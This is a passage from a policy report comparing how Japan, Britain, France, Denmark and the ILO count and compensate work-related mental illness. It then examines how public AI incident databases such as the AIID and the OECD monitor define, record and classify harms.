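| 2025 | 1,254 | 217 | 26.8% | 4,958 | 1,082 | 28.2% |

In fiscal 2025 the recognised cases included 67 deaths from heart disease or stroke and 76 suicides or attempted suicides. Another 28 people or families, not counted in the table, won recognition for mental illness that year on appeal or in court.

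Earlier changes to the criteria had quick effects. In national figures from the Tokushima Labour Bureau, a regional office of the ministry, heart and stroke claims rose from 690 to 819 after the 2001 criteria came in, while recognitions rose from 143 to 317. In the first full year of the 2011 criteria, recognitions for mental illness rose from 325 to 475 while claims fell slightly. Many of the additional people recognised would have been refused under the old rules, and the increases do not reflect a sudden rise in illness from work.

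The rise since 2021 is harder to explain, because long hours have become less common. Among employees who work at least 40 hours a week, the share working 60 or more fell from 10.9% in 2019 to 7.7% in 2025. In its June 2026 papers, the ministry attributes some of the extra mental illness claims to the addition of bullying to the table in 2020 and customer abuse in 2023, and to a 2022 rule requiring every employer to take steps against bullying. For heart disease and stroke, it cites an ageing workforce and the 2021 revision. An official of the Japanese Nursing Association told the ministry that nurses and employers now see claiming as an ordinary right.

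*Reasons for the Increase in Mental Disorders from Overwork and Measures to Prevent Them*, a government-funded study by Yoshikawa, adds that mental illness in general has become more common and that work may have become more stressful. These explanations match the rows of the invented RSI table, and the ministry cannot yet say how much each contributes. Recognition rates have fallen, which could be because people with weaker cases have started to claim or because assessors have become stricter.

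### Unrecorded hours and families who do not claim

When working hours are used to measure fatigue, an employer's poor records can hide it. Matsuri Takahashi, another 24-year-old at Dentsu, took her own life in December 2015. Her reported overtime was 69.9 hours in October and 69.5 in November, just under the company's limit of 70. The labour office checked the building's gate records and found about 105 hours of overtime in the month before she became depressed. It recognised her death as work-related in 2016.

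The ministry has responded by requiring better records. In 2017 it told employers to check working time against objective evidence such as time cards and computer logs, and since 2019 the law has required this for almost all staff. But under discretionary contracts, the employer counts a fixed number of hours regardless of how long the person actually works. In a ministry survey, 9.3% of employees on these contracts worked 60 hours a week or more, compared with 5.4% of similar employees on ordinary contracts. In fiscal 2025 the ministry decided only 33 claims from people on discretionary contracts and recognised 11.

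Many families never claim compensation. Police attributed nearly 2,900 suicides in 2023 at least partly to problems at work, while the ministry received 212 compensation claims for suicide or attempted suicide in that fiscal year. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the police count includes the self-employed and civil servants, most of whom this scheme does not cover, and because a problem at work need not have been the main cause or serious enough to qualify. Even so, the police figure is more than thirteen times the number of claims, so some of the families who did not claim probably had a valid case.

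The families have practical reasons for not claiming. They have five years to apply for a survivors' pension or lump sum, and they usually have to reconstruct the dead worker's hours, sometimes while the employer disputes the figures. But the payments are considerable. Takahashi, in *Workers' Compensation Payments for Karoshi and an Assessment by Disease*, calculated that the scheme paid an average of about 12 million yen in the first year after recognising a suicide, and about 4.3 million after recognising a mental illness that the worker had survived.

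Bereaved families campaigned for Japan's law against overwork deaths, the *Act on Promotion of Preventive Measures against Karoshi* (2014). Its third article states that the true extent of the problem is not sufficiently known. The law requires research into this, and the ministry now surveys workers as well as counting claims. Akinai (2026), in *4,958 Workers' Compensation Claims for Mental Disorders*, reports from this year's government white paper that more than 40% of construction site supervisors and bus drivers showed signs of possible depression or anxiety. Questionnaires cannot diagnose anyone or identify the cause of their symptoms, but they reach people who have never filed a claim.

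### Thresholds that become targets

Ministry officials and the families' lawyers use the term "karoshi line" for 100 hours of overtime in one month, or a monthly average of 80. Labour bureaus teach this threshold to employers, as Shirakawa (2025) does in the training slides *Corporate Risks of Overwork and Practical Responses*. A company that knows the threshold can plan to keep its employees' overtime just below it.

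Parliament then used the same figures in a 2018 reform of overtime law. The normal limit is 45 hours of overtime a month, but an agreement with staff can raise this to just under 100 hours in a single month and an average of 80 over two to six months. The legal maximum is therefore roughly the level at which officials treat work as a likely cause of death. Hürriyet Daily News, in *Japan to relax overtime regulation under workaholic PM*, cites ministry figures showing that about 40% of businesses have agreements allowing up to 100 hours, though their employees may not actually work that long.

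Until August 2026, labour inspectors urged companies to keep overtime to 45 hours a month even when their agreements allowed more. The ministry dropped this uniform advice from 1 September as part of a growth strategy under Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi, after complaints from businesses short of staff. The national association of karoshi lawyers had objected in June that the risk already starts to rise once overtime passes 45 hours and that the number of claims is not falling. It also cited a government survey from late 2025 in which about 30% of workers wanted shorter hours and about 10% wanted longer ones.

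The ministry replied that inspectors will now check whether each workplace has adequate measures to protect its employees' health, according to News On Japan's *Japan's Revised Labor Guidelines Focus on Workers' Health*. It has also promised to keep monitoring companies and to give guidance against excessive overtime (The Straits Times, *Japan to relax overtime regulation under workaholic PM Sanae Takaichi*, 2026). The first full fiscal year under the new policy begins in April 2027.

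## Work-related stress in Britain, France, Denmark and on the international list

Japan counts mental illness from work by the claims it accepts, whereas Britain relies on a survey. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) estimates that 891,000 workers in Great Britain had stress, depression or anxiety caused or made worse by their work in 2025/26. These cases made up 49% of all work-related ill health and led to the loss of 18.2 million working days. The estimate was 964,000 a year earlier, according to *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Great Britain £24.6bn a year* (Ingham, 2026), but the long-term trend is upwards. The British Safety Council's *Work related stress, anxiety and depression reach record high, HSE stats show* gives rates of about 1,380 cases per 100,000 workers in 2001/02, when the series began, and 2,770 in 2024/25.

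British employers do not have to report any of these cases, and the state does not pay for them as a disease.

The estimate comes from the Labour Force Survey, which covers about 37,000 households a quarter. Respondents say whether they have been ill and whether work was to blame, and nobody checks the answers against medical records. HSE accepts that stress is inherently difficult to measure. The survey picks up people who have never seen a doctor, but also some whose symptoms a doctor would consider normal.

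### What British employers must report

Employers must report certain injuries and diseases to the authorities under regulations known as RIDDOR. The number of diseases they must report by name fell from 47 to six in 2013, after a government review found the rules too complicated. The six include asthma, dermatitis and cramp of the hand or forearm. Employers must also report cancers and infections caused by exposure at work.

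In April 2026 HSE's *Consultation on proposals for The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences* (2026) proposed a list of 19 diseases. It would bring back nine, including asbestosis, and add four, including hearing loss from noise. HSE considered work-related stress and suicide but left both out. For stress, it cited unexplained "wider organisational considerations" and the difficulty of defining stress so that employers in different industries report it consistently. In the consultation form, HSE asked which other diseases should be on the list, apart from those two. The law firm Clyde & Co's briefing *HSE launches public consultation on RIDDOR Reforms* (2026) calls the omission of stress surprising, because HSE's ten-year strategy singles out mental health and stress.

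Stress is hard to define, but depression is much easier, and doctors diagnose it every day. Employers report asthma only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and they could do the same with depression. The other half of each entry, which describes the work, is harder to write. Asthma is reportable if the job involves significant or regular exposure to a substance known to cause it, and nobody has written an equivalent phrase for workload or bullying. In an exchange reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister answered a question about reporting stress by pointing out that stress is not always work-related. Asthma is not always work-related either, which is why its entry describes the work.

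HSE's case for restoring silicosis to the list also applies to stress. It learns of silicosis mainly from lung specialists and coroners. The specialists' reports are anonymous, so they show trends but don't tell inspectors which workplaces to visit. A coroner's report arrives after the worker has died. The Labour Force Survey also can't identify workplaces, because its responses are confidential. HSE can use it to estimate that 891,000 people are ill, but not to find out who employs them.

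The number of reports may be one of the unexplained considerations. Ingham reports that employers notified HSE of 58,298 non-fatal injuries in 2025/26, while 688,000 workers told the survey that they had been injured. Much of the gap exists because employers need only report more serious injuries, such as those that stop someone doing their normal work for more than seven days. But people with work-related stress, depression or anxiety took an average of 20.4 days off. If only one in five of the 891,000 cases were reportable, employers would have to report about 178,000 cases, about three times the number of injuries they reported.

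HSE excludes suicide from reporting on the grounds that only coroners, or the equivalent authorities in Scotland, can decide that a death was suicide, and that employers cannot see the dead person's medical records. This is a good reason not to ask employers to judge the cause, but a weaker reason not to ask them for a notification once the coroner has ruled, since American employers already log injuries without admitting fault. Greater Manchester Hazards Centre's *We want HSE to make work related suicide RIDDOR reportable* (2026) sets out the campaign for reporting, which the Police Federation supports, and cites 100 suicides and 200 attempted suicides among police officers between 2022 and 2025.

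Without such reports, the government has little information to work from. In August 2026 Scott Arthur, a member of Parliament, asked what information the Department for Work and Pensions held on the number of work-related suicides over five years. The minister's reply, in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), described the national strategies on suicide and stress but gave no number. Japan's police, by contrast, count suicides linked to problems at work.

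Some workers try to fit stress into existing records. *Stress as an industrial injury*, a guide from UCU, the union for university and college staff, encourages members to get stressful incidents recorded as accidents where they can, but acknowledges that an employer may refuse.

### Why Britain does not pay for stress as a disease

The Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Stress at Work as a Prescribed Disease and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (2004) rejected listing stress as a prescribed disease, partly because the word refers both to pressure at work and to the illness that may follow. The council also found specific disorders such as depression harder to verify than most listed diseases, since there is no laboratory test for them. It did not treat this as decisive, because it had already recommended listing vibration white finger, a disorder of the blood vessels and nerves in the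 hand, largely on the basis of symptoms. Nor did it object that depression is common and has many causes, since the same is true of miners' bronchitis.

The council's main difficulty was establishing exposure. Work can be stressful because there is too much or too little of it, because it is too complicated or too dull, or because the boss is unpleasant. The council knew of no reliable way to confirm afterwards that such pressures had existed or how strong they had been. People who fall ill look for an explanation and may settle on the wrong one. A court can investigate one person's job in detail, but the council thought this far too expensive for a benefits office. The council saw the same problem with heart disease, even though it is easy to diagnose. The Whitehall study of British civil servants had found more heart disease at each step down in rank and control over work, but the council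 still could not see how an official would measure the stress.

Japanese officials investigate overwork and bullying in individual claims, using a table of events. This shows that a compensation scheme can do what the council thought impractical, although the investigations take time.

The council tried another approach after someone at a public meeting in 2015 asked about teachers. Officials could verify a person's job even if they could not verify stress, so the Industrial Injuries Advisory Council's *Anxiety and depression in teachers and healthcare workers* (2017) looked for occupations in which the risk of anxiety or depression was more than doubled. It considered only studies with a comparison group. It gave most weight to full psychiatric assessments, less to questionnaires, and least to people's own reports of being ill. It excluded stress, burnout and distress, and also PTSD because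 the accident rules already covered it.

Health workers came closest. Danish researchers compared nearly 29,000 people treated in hospital for depression, anxiety or related disorders with about 145,000 others. Men in health professions had 1.79 times the usual risk of depression and similar disorders, and women had 1.56 times. Male nurses had 3.46 times the usual risk, but among women only midwives and head nurses had more than twice the usual risk. Other studies found smaller differences.

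In Denmark, suicide was more than twice as common among doctors as among primary school teachers. The council was unsure how to interpret this, because doctors know how to obtain and use lethal drugs. Anaesthetics were involved in half of the suicides of British anaesthetists and in under 5% of those of other working doctors.

A few other jobs passed the threshold in single studies, but the council could not confirm the results elsewhere. In an American survey, typists had about three times the odds of major depression, and the odds for data entry workers were slightly higher still. In a British survey, secretaries and people in related jobs had somewhat lower odds of mental illness than average. The council did not recommend listing any occupation.

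Comparing occupations will miss harm that is equally common in all of them. Suppose that 5% of workers in every job have a bullying manager, and that 10% of workers become depressed without bullying and 30% with it. Among 1,000 nurses, 95 of the 950 who are not bullied become depressed, as do 15 of the 50 who are, for a total of 110. The total for 1,000 clerks is also 110, so the relative risk for nurses compared with clerks is 1. Yet the relative risk from bullying is 3, which easily passes the council's test, and 10 of the 15 bullied nurses who become depressed are excess cases. The council cannot list bullying because officials cannot verify it, and the council would never detect the harm by looking only at job titles.

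### France and the 25% threshold

France has no table for any mental illness, so each claim has to be proved individually. A regional committee of doctors has to find that the person's usual work was the essential and direct cause. The illness must also have killed the person or be expected to cause permanent incapacity of at least 25%. A doctor at the insurance fund estimates the incapacity first, and a claim below the threshold never reaches the committee. The government lowered the threshold from two-thirds to 25% in 2002. A 2015 law stated that mental illnesses can qualify, but it did not change the threshold.

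In 2004 Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council noted that early French experience suggested a very low success rate for mental health claims. The French health insurance system recognised 596 mental illnesses as occupational diseases in 2016 and more than 1,500 in 2023. In 2016 it treated far more cases of mental ill health, about 10,000, as accidents at work, because an employee who breaks down after a specific event at work can use the accident rules, which have no 25% threshold.

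A test of permanent incapacity suits scarred lungs better than depression, because someone who spends ten months unable to work and then recovers may have little permanent incapacity. The French scale for rating injuries at work suggests 10–20% for a depressive state with persistent fatigue, and at least 50% for severe melancholic depression. So a claimant at the lower end may not get a hearing, even if they are certain that work was the cause and a psychiatrist agrees. Workers with a disease in one of the tables don't have to meet a minimum level of permanent incapacity.

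In 2017 a National Assembly committee, whose rapporteur was Gérard Sebaoun, recommended trying a threshold of 10%. In 2018 the Assembly rejected a bill from François Ruffin, a left-wing member, that would have created tables for mental illness caused by burnout. Supporters of change argue that the threshold protects the employers' insurance fund from claims by people whose work made them ill. Opponents fear higher contributions and a large number of claims for illnesses in which work is one of several causes.

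Opponents also cite the French Academy of Medicine, which concluded in 2016 that burnout is not a medical diagnosis. This is a good argument against a table for burnout, but not against a lower threshold. The committees already recognise depression and anxiety, and a claim for depression does not become vaguer because the expected incapacity is 15% rather than 25%. The objection about cost and the number of claims is stronger. Britain could in principle reject that objection for the same reason as France, since a committee would still have to find that work was the essential cause.

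### Denmark's list

The British council wrote in March 2004 that no country had yet listed a mental disorder as an occupational disease. Denmark listed PTSD within a year, after a reform of its industrial injury law relaxed the evidence needed for listing a disease. The new list applied to diseases reported from January 2005. The PTSD entry covers traumatic events or situations, short or long, that were exceptionally threatening or catastrophic.

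The Danish words "or long duration" would greatly help a firefighter like Mr Faulds, because someone worn down by 31 incidents could rely on all of them. The British council's 2004 guidance requires a highly traumatic "single event", such as being trapped in a burning building, so he would have to pick out the incidents that did the damage.

The Danish entry also left some people out. Its criteria called for symptoms to appear fairly soon after the trauma, but some soldiers who had served abroad were diagnosed only years later. In 2014 the Danish parliament passed a separate law to compensate them.

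Denmark's list of occupational diseases has no general entry for stress or ordinary depression. A 2008 review led by Jens Peter Bonde, a Danish specialist in occupational medicine, covered sixteen studies that had followed about 63,000 employees. People who reported stressful conditions were more likely to become depressed later, but the studies relied heavily on employees' own descriptions of their jobs. Someone becoming depressed may describe an unchanged job more bleakly, so the review did not establish that the conditions caused the illness.

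Danish hospital registers avoid part of this problem, because doctors make the diagnoses and official records supply the occupations. But the results depend on how researchers make the comparison. Education staff had 1.2 to 1.7 times the risk of hospital treatment for depression or anxiety when researchers compared them with people in all occupations outside teaching, health care and similar work. When researchers compared them with clerical staff instead and sorted some jobs differently, the range for women was 0.94 to 1.58. The registers also miss people who were treated only by a family doctor or not at all, and these are probably most people with work-related depression.

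A Danish claimant with an unlisted illness can ask for a committee to consider it, and the committee may recommend recognition if the special nature of the work was the sole or main cause. Like the French test, this requires individual proof and does little for people whose jobs were too much for them but not unusual.

### The international list of 2010

The ILO's *List of occupational diseases (revised 2010)* (2010) was the first version with a section on mental and behavioural disorders. That section has one named entry, PTSD, followed by an open item for other disorders. Stress, burnout and depression do not appear by name. By comparison, the section on chemicals has forty named entries before its open item.

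Employers had objected to open items. At a meeting in December 2005, experts nominated by governments, employers and workers agreed on every named disease, including those in the new mental health section, but produced two lists. The governments' and workers' experts included open items in theirs. The employers' experts left them out and began their list with general criteria that every disease would have to meet. Talks in 2008 produced a compromise that kept the open items. The criteria guided the choice of entries but did not appear in the list.

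The open item for mental disorders uses the same test as the one for cancers, so a country may establish the link to work by its own methods. Japan's event table would presumably qualify as such a method. The international list is only meant to assist countries, so Britain can leave the open item out of its own compensation list, and so far it has done so.

Under the ILO's criteria, a disease should be more frequent among exposed workers than in the general population, and scientific evidence should show a clearly defined pattern of illness after exposure. Preferably, more than one country should already list the disease or compensate workers for it. This last criterion means the international list mostly follows national ones. If the British council was right that no country listed a mental disorder in early 2004, the ILO would have struggled to include one much sooner than it did.

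### What a diagnosis settles

PTSD reached both the Danish and the international list while depression did not, probably mainly because of how psychiatrists define PTSD. The American Psychiatric Association introduced the diagnosis in the third edition of its diagnostic manual in 1980, after years of campaigning by Vietnam veterans and sympathetic psychiatrists. The previous edition, from 1968, had no equivalent. The new diagnosis required a traumatic event that would distress almost anyone and was outside the usual range of human experience.

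A doctor cannot diagnose PTSD without identifying the event that caused it, so officials only have to check that the event happened and that it happened at work. Doctors diagnose depression from its symptoms. The World Health Organization's ICD-10 classification of diseases requires at least four out of ten symptoms, lasting two weeks or more, and a person can meet that definition after a bereavement, after months of overwork or for no apparent reason. A claim for depression therefore needs separate evidence that work caused it.

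Burnout is the opposite case. In the ICD-11, the eleventh revision of its disease classification, the World Health Organization defines burnout as the result of "chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed", with exhaustion, cynicism about or distance from one's job, and reduced effectiveness at work. The definition applies only to work, so burnout is occupational by definition, as telegraphists' cramp was. But the organisation calls burnout an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition, and made this explicit in May 2019 after newspapers had reported that it now considered burnout a disease. The table compares the three.

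| Condition | Recognised disorder? | Does the definition include the cause? | Position in the schemes described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD | Yes | Yes, a traumatic event | Named by Denmark and the ILO; payable in Britain only as an accident |
| Depression | Yes | No | Individual proof in France and Denmark; event ratings in Japan |
| Burnout | No | Yes, stress at work | Not listed by name in any of them |

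The table suggests that a mental condition gets onto a list most easily when it is defined as an illness with an identifiable cause. Burnout would only need to be reclassified from a phenomenon to a disorder to meet both conditions. That would not help a benefits official much, however, because somebody would still have to find out whether the workplace stress had been chronic, and the British council's objection about verifying exposure would apply in full.

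The Oxford lawyer Anne Davies observes that stress is not a diagnosable medical condition, although it can cause mental and physical illness. People lose benefits because of this. A doctor who writes "work-related stress" on an employee's sick note has given a cause but no disease, and writing "depression" instead identifies a disease without linking it to work.

Definitions also go out of date. The British council's 2004 guidance on PTSD cited the fourth edition of the American manual, published in 1994. That edition had dropped the requirement that the event be outside usual human experience, because assaults and car crashes are common and still cause the disorder. The council nevertheless wrote that the event should be "quite outside the realms of normal human experience", close to the manual's 1980 wording. It was free to set a stricter rule than psychiatrists use, but a claimant with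 a valid diagnosis could fail to meet that rule.

### One harm, several counts

Researchers have measured teachers' mental health by several methods, and the council's 2017 paper lets readers compare the results. A figure above 1 means that teachers, or education workers generally, had worse mental health than the comparison group.

| Measure | Who decides that there is a case | Teachers or education workers compared with others |
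|---|---|---|
| British survey, work-related stress, depression and anxiety, 2008–2011 | The worker | More than 2 |
| British survey using standardised psychiatric questions, 2000 | Rules applied to the worker's answers | About 1.2 (15% against 13%) |
| Danish register of new antidepressant use, 2001–2006 | The prescribing doctor | 1.4, possibly by chance |
| Danish hospital contacts for mood disorders, 2001–2005 | A hospital doctor | 1.1 for men and 0.95 for women |

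The figures come from two countries and slightly different occupational groups, so the ranking is rough. Still, teachers appear to have more than double the risk according to their own reports, but hardly any extra risk according to hospital diagnoses. Both results may be correct. The British survey measured illness that people blamed on work, and teachers may be more likely than others to do so, rightly or wrongly. Hospital records include depression from every cause, but only severe cases. A compensation scheme that pays for severe, diagnosed illness has reason to prefer the hospital figures. HSE wants to know where working conditions need attention, so it has reason to prefer the survey, as the council acknowledged.

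Two surveys can also disagree widely. EU-OSHA, the European Union's agency for safety at work, reports that 29% of workers in the EU experience stress, anxiety or depression caused or made worse by work. The British rate in 2024/25 was about a tenth of that, at 2,770 per 100,000 workers, or 964,000 people. The gap is more likely to come from the survey questions than from healthier working life in Britain, since far more people will say that they have felt stressed than that they have suffered from an illness.

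Even the direction of the trend depends on who reports. Britain has a voluntary scheme in which doctors record illness they think work has caused. In a blog post, Dominic Cooper scaled up the mental health cases from participating family doctors to allow for the many who do not take part. By his calculation, cases have fallen considerably since 2005, whereas HSE's survey rate has risen. His method assumes that the participating doctors are typical and have kept reporting as diligently as before, but they may well tire of filling in forms over the years, which would exaggerate the fall. The survey may overstate the rise, because people have become more willing to talk about mental health and may now report feelings they would have kept quiet about in 2001.

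For Britain alone, the count of work-related stress, depression and anxiety is zero in employers' disease reports and 891,000 in HSE's survey, and it would be perhaps ten million if British workers were asked the EU's question. The fall of 73,000 in HSE's latest estimate is small next to those differences. It can be read as a change in workers' health only because HSE used the same survey in both years.

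## Public AI incident databases and their harm categories

The people who run the three most commonly cited public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on the news. They have no equivalent of the survey in which Britain's Health and Safety Executive can ask 37,000 households a quarter whether work has made anyone ill. The AI Incident Database (AIID), maintained by a small non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, started as a spreadsheet in 2018 and opened to the public in 2020. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body with 38 mostly rich members, launched its AI incidents monitor in 2023. The third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC).

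In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026), the AIID's director, McGregor, describes settling on the word "incident" because "accidents" and "failures" left out intended harm, "recalls" and "crashes" were too specific, and "vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" were "not event-y". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) explains that requiring an event left the editors, within two years of the launch, with a backlog of submissions that described only a risk. The editors now keep such material separately, under the looser heading of "issues".

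### From news story to coded record

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had scrapped a secret AI recruiting tool that was biased against women. The AIID lists this as Incident 37, with a title describing how the tool down-ranked female applicants. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the editors' current rules for turning such a story into a record.

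First, anyone can submit the article as a "report", with its original title, author, date and full text. An editor then looks for an existing record of the same event, because the AIID treats each article as evidence and keeps one record per event, identified by an incident ID. A second newspaper's version, a later lawsuit or a regulator's reply would all join the Reuters story under Incident 37.

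If there is no record yet, the editor asks whether (1) there is a specific event, (2) an AI system can be identified, (3) the system helped cause the harm, (4) harm occurred or nearly occurred, and (5) at least one source supports the essentials. The recruiting tool meets the first criterion because a traceable series of occurrences is enough, so nobody has to find a specific application that the tool unfairly marked down. For the third, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The victims don't need to be named individually. For hiring cases, Atherton and McGregor suggest a group such as "women job applicants".

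The editor then enters the date of the harmful event or, if the harm went on for some time, the date it began, such as that of the earliest documented discriminatory decision. If that date isn't available, the editor uses the date of a lawsuit or complaint, or, as a last resort, the article's publication date. When a source gives the date of the harm itself, this avoids much of the problem with mesothelioma deaths, whose yearly count reflects working conditions decades earlier.

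Finally, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and fills in who built the system, who used it and whom it harmed. Other people may add harm codes later. Under the harm taxonomy most closely associated with the AIID, the recruiting tool would most naturally count as differential treatment on the basis of sex. The wording of the description matters, because articles about the same event can disagree. Ledford found in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (2025) that some coverage of the Amazon tool blamed sexist training data, while other coverage suggested that such software outperforms human judgement.

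Incident 37 exists because a reporter learned that one company had built and dropped a recruiting tool. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to file a study of a pattern as an issue unless it identifies particular cases. A study showing that recruiting software in general ranks women slightly lower than equally qualified men would therefore be filed as an issue if it identified no particular cases, and the women in it would not appear among the incidents, however many there were.

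### An event, a circumstance or something sudden

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the three collections' definitions. The table lists the differences that matter most for slow harm.

| Collection | What an incident is | Does harm have to have happened? |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | An "event" | No, near harm also counts |
| OECD monitor | An "event, circumstance or series of events" | Yes |
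| AIAAIC | A "sudden" event that becomes public | No, potential harm also counts |

The OECD monitor also collects "hazards", which OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines as events or circumstances that could plausibly lead to an incident. Laws that require companies to report serious incidents have their own definitions.

Read literally, the OECD's definition covers slow harm most readily and AIAAIC's least. Under the OECD's definition, a year of relying on a chatbot is a circumstance, if not an event, and an illness that follows is harm to a person's health. AIAAIC's word "sudden" would exclude that year, much as "accident" excluded the slate worker who had breathed stone dust for most of his career.

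In practice, the wording of a database's definition matters less than it might seem. Atherton and McGregor accept a "traceable episode" as well as a single event, and they say repeated harmful interaction or psychological injury can make a chatbot's bad answers an incident. AIAAIC has accepted at least one record that runs from 2019 to 2024, so its incidents need not be sudden in practice. The OECD's broad wording makes little difference if its monitor only finds what journalists have written about.

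A looser unit also makes it harder to say where one incident ends and the next begins. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, could not say when the algorithm's part in this began. They also could not say when the harm ended, because the authorities had taken many of the children into foster care. The AIID has one record for the whole scandal, though each family could reasonably have had its own, and a single court filing with an invented citation can also be one record.

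In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the AIID indexes harms that show only in the aggregate, but that these are the most difficult cases to analyse. One of their examples was an allegation that YouTube had disproportionately recommended videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Atherton and McGregor's 2026 guide seems stricter. Under its default rules, editors treat a statistical disparity as an issue until someone identifies specific incidents behind it. An editor who applied that rule to the YouTube record might well reclassify it as an issue, although editors may depart from the defaults.

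### What the news leaves out

A few people do most of the collecting for the AI Incident Database (AIID). Richards, Benn and Zilka analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most submitters had sent in only one. The busiest were current or former editors. The number of incidents recorded in a given year therefore depends partly on how much time a few people had. To include a case, the editors asked only for a "plausible argument" that harm had occurred. That is a far lower standard than any compensation scheme uses, but it is reasonable because the database doesn't pay compensation.

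AIAAIC also takes submissions from the public and reviews them by hand. The OECD's monitor uses a commercial service called Event Registry, which, according to Ledford, tracks news around the world, groups articles into incidents and classifies the harm automatically. The monitor takes each incident's headline and summary from the article on the website with the most traffic.

All three methods miss what journalists do not cover. Hoffmann and Frase noted in *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (2023) that more than 99% of the AIID's reports in March 2023 were in English. They also thought the database probably had too many newsworthy harms and too few problems that companies had caught before release. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, suspected that the press over-reports deepfake impersonations because they are sensational and easy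 to understand. People who secretly use AI at school or work try not to be found out, so that use rarely becomes a story.

Slow harm is also hard to notice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that companies may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection entirely to the people affected. But a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may not see the dependence as harm, may blame something else, and is unlikely to contact a newspaper. Telecom Australia likewise knew only about the operators who came forward.

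Ledford tested how well two of the collections reveal harm to workers. The OECD monitor has a tag for workers as affected parties, and a search for American incidents between January 2023 and the start of August 2024 returned 600, covered in 6,744 articles. The AIID had no such tag, so Ledford downloaded the whole database, which then held 721 incidents, searched the articles for terms such as "hiring", "scheduling" and "workplace", and read the matches. Only 57 incidents involved harm or risk to people at work.

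The OECD monitor's 600 worker incidents came from one country over nineteen months, while the AIID's 57 came from every country and year in the database. Part of the gap is due to different definitions. The OECD monitor had marked 35% of its worker incidents as future threats, and Ledford left speculative harm out of the AIID set. Removing the future threats still leaves about 390 incidents, nearly seven times as many as in the AIID. The OECD's tag covers both people who build AI and people whose jobs AI changes. A policymaker could not use either number to measure how much AI was harming workers.

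The sample also leaned towards some industries. Among worker incidents in arts, entertainment and recreation, 70% were future threats, and reporters had covered the Hollywood strikes over AI heavily. Ledford warned that relying on the news may overrepresent such industries. Finding relevant records in the AIID also depended on the words reporters used. A search for "scheduling" returned six incidents, all about contested shift-management software, while "compensation" returned 33, of which only 11 concerned labour. Ledford doubted that incident reporting, which has its roots in risk management, was enough for understanding AI's risks to workers, and suggested epidemiology as one alternative. Britain took roughly that step in 1946, when Parliament let officials presume a cause from evidence about groups.

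### Tangible harm, intangible harm and psychological harm

A database's harm taxonomy determines which harms its users can count. The best-known taxonomy for the AIID comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre. Its framework, by Hoffmann and Frase, divides harm into tangible and intangible. Tangible harm, such as death, injury, financial loss and property damage, is material, so an outsider can observe it and verify it afterwards. Intangible harm, such as psychological harm, pain, damage to a reputation and loss of trust, usually cannot be observed directly, even if its effects can.

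They make this split because people agree more about tangible harm. One of their examples is a child who sees a violent video on YouTube. A bystander could see the video and the child's tears, but the harm might occur without tears or a bystander, and it would be very hard to verify later. A broken arm is much easier to verify. They also describe a Scottish football club whose AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and so missed the match. Some people might call this a disappointment for the fans, and others might say that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress.

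CSET's treatment of psychological harm has changed between editions. The first, from 2021, treated it the same way as other types of harm. Of the 100 incidents counted in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, 19 involved harm to social or political systems, 18 psychological harm, 17 harm to physical health or safety, 16 harm to civil liberties and 12 financial harm. An incident could involve more than one type.

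The severity scale in that edition fitted psychological harm less well. "Moderate" covered non-fatal injuries and material effects on civil liberties, money or property, or social and political interests. "Severe" meant grave injury, death or serious disruption of the same interests. Neither definition mentioned mental health. An annotator could record that a chatbot had caused depression, but could rate it as more than minor only by calling it an injury.

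The second edition, which Hoffmann and Frase presented in 2023, has no category for psychological harm, though they name it as a relevant intangible harm and say that future editions may record it. For now, annotators record three intangible harms: detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, differential treatment of a protected group, and violations of rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these because they occurred relatively frequently in the AIID, they interested policymakers, and annotators could judge them with sufficient certainty.

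Psychological harm was the second most common type in the first edition, so rarity is a poor reason for leaving it out. However, the 100 incidents were not a random sample, and annotators' habits may have changed. Uncertainty was probably the stronger reason. Britain's Industrial Injuries Advisory Council had a similar worry when it rejected stress as a prescribed disease, but it was deciding who should receive a benefit. CSET's annotators were only describing events, so they could have tolerated more doubt.

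The omission could also lead to psychological harm being counted inconsistently. Hoffmann and Frase note that psychological harm can lead to medical treatment, the cost of which is a tangible loss. A man who has a breakdown after months of talking to a chatbot could therefore be counted under the second edition because of his hospital bill, but might not be counted if he never sought treatment.

Not every incident in the AI Incident Database counts as AI harm under CSET's definition, which requires that an entity experienced harm or potential harm directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. In the database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of the 28 transport incidents met the definition, compared with 7 of 15 in health and social work and 6 of 15 in education. These numbers are small, and some incidents may have been excluded because the systems involved were not AI by CSET's standards, but the pattern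 is consistent with a definition that suits crashes better than harm in clinics or classrooms. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no taxonomy covers the whole database.

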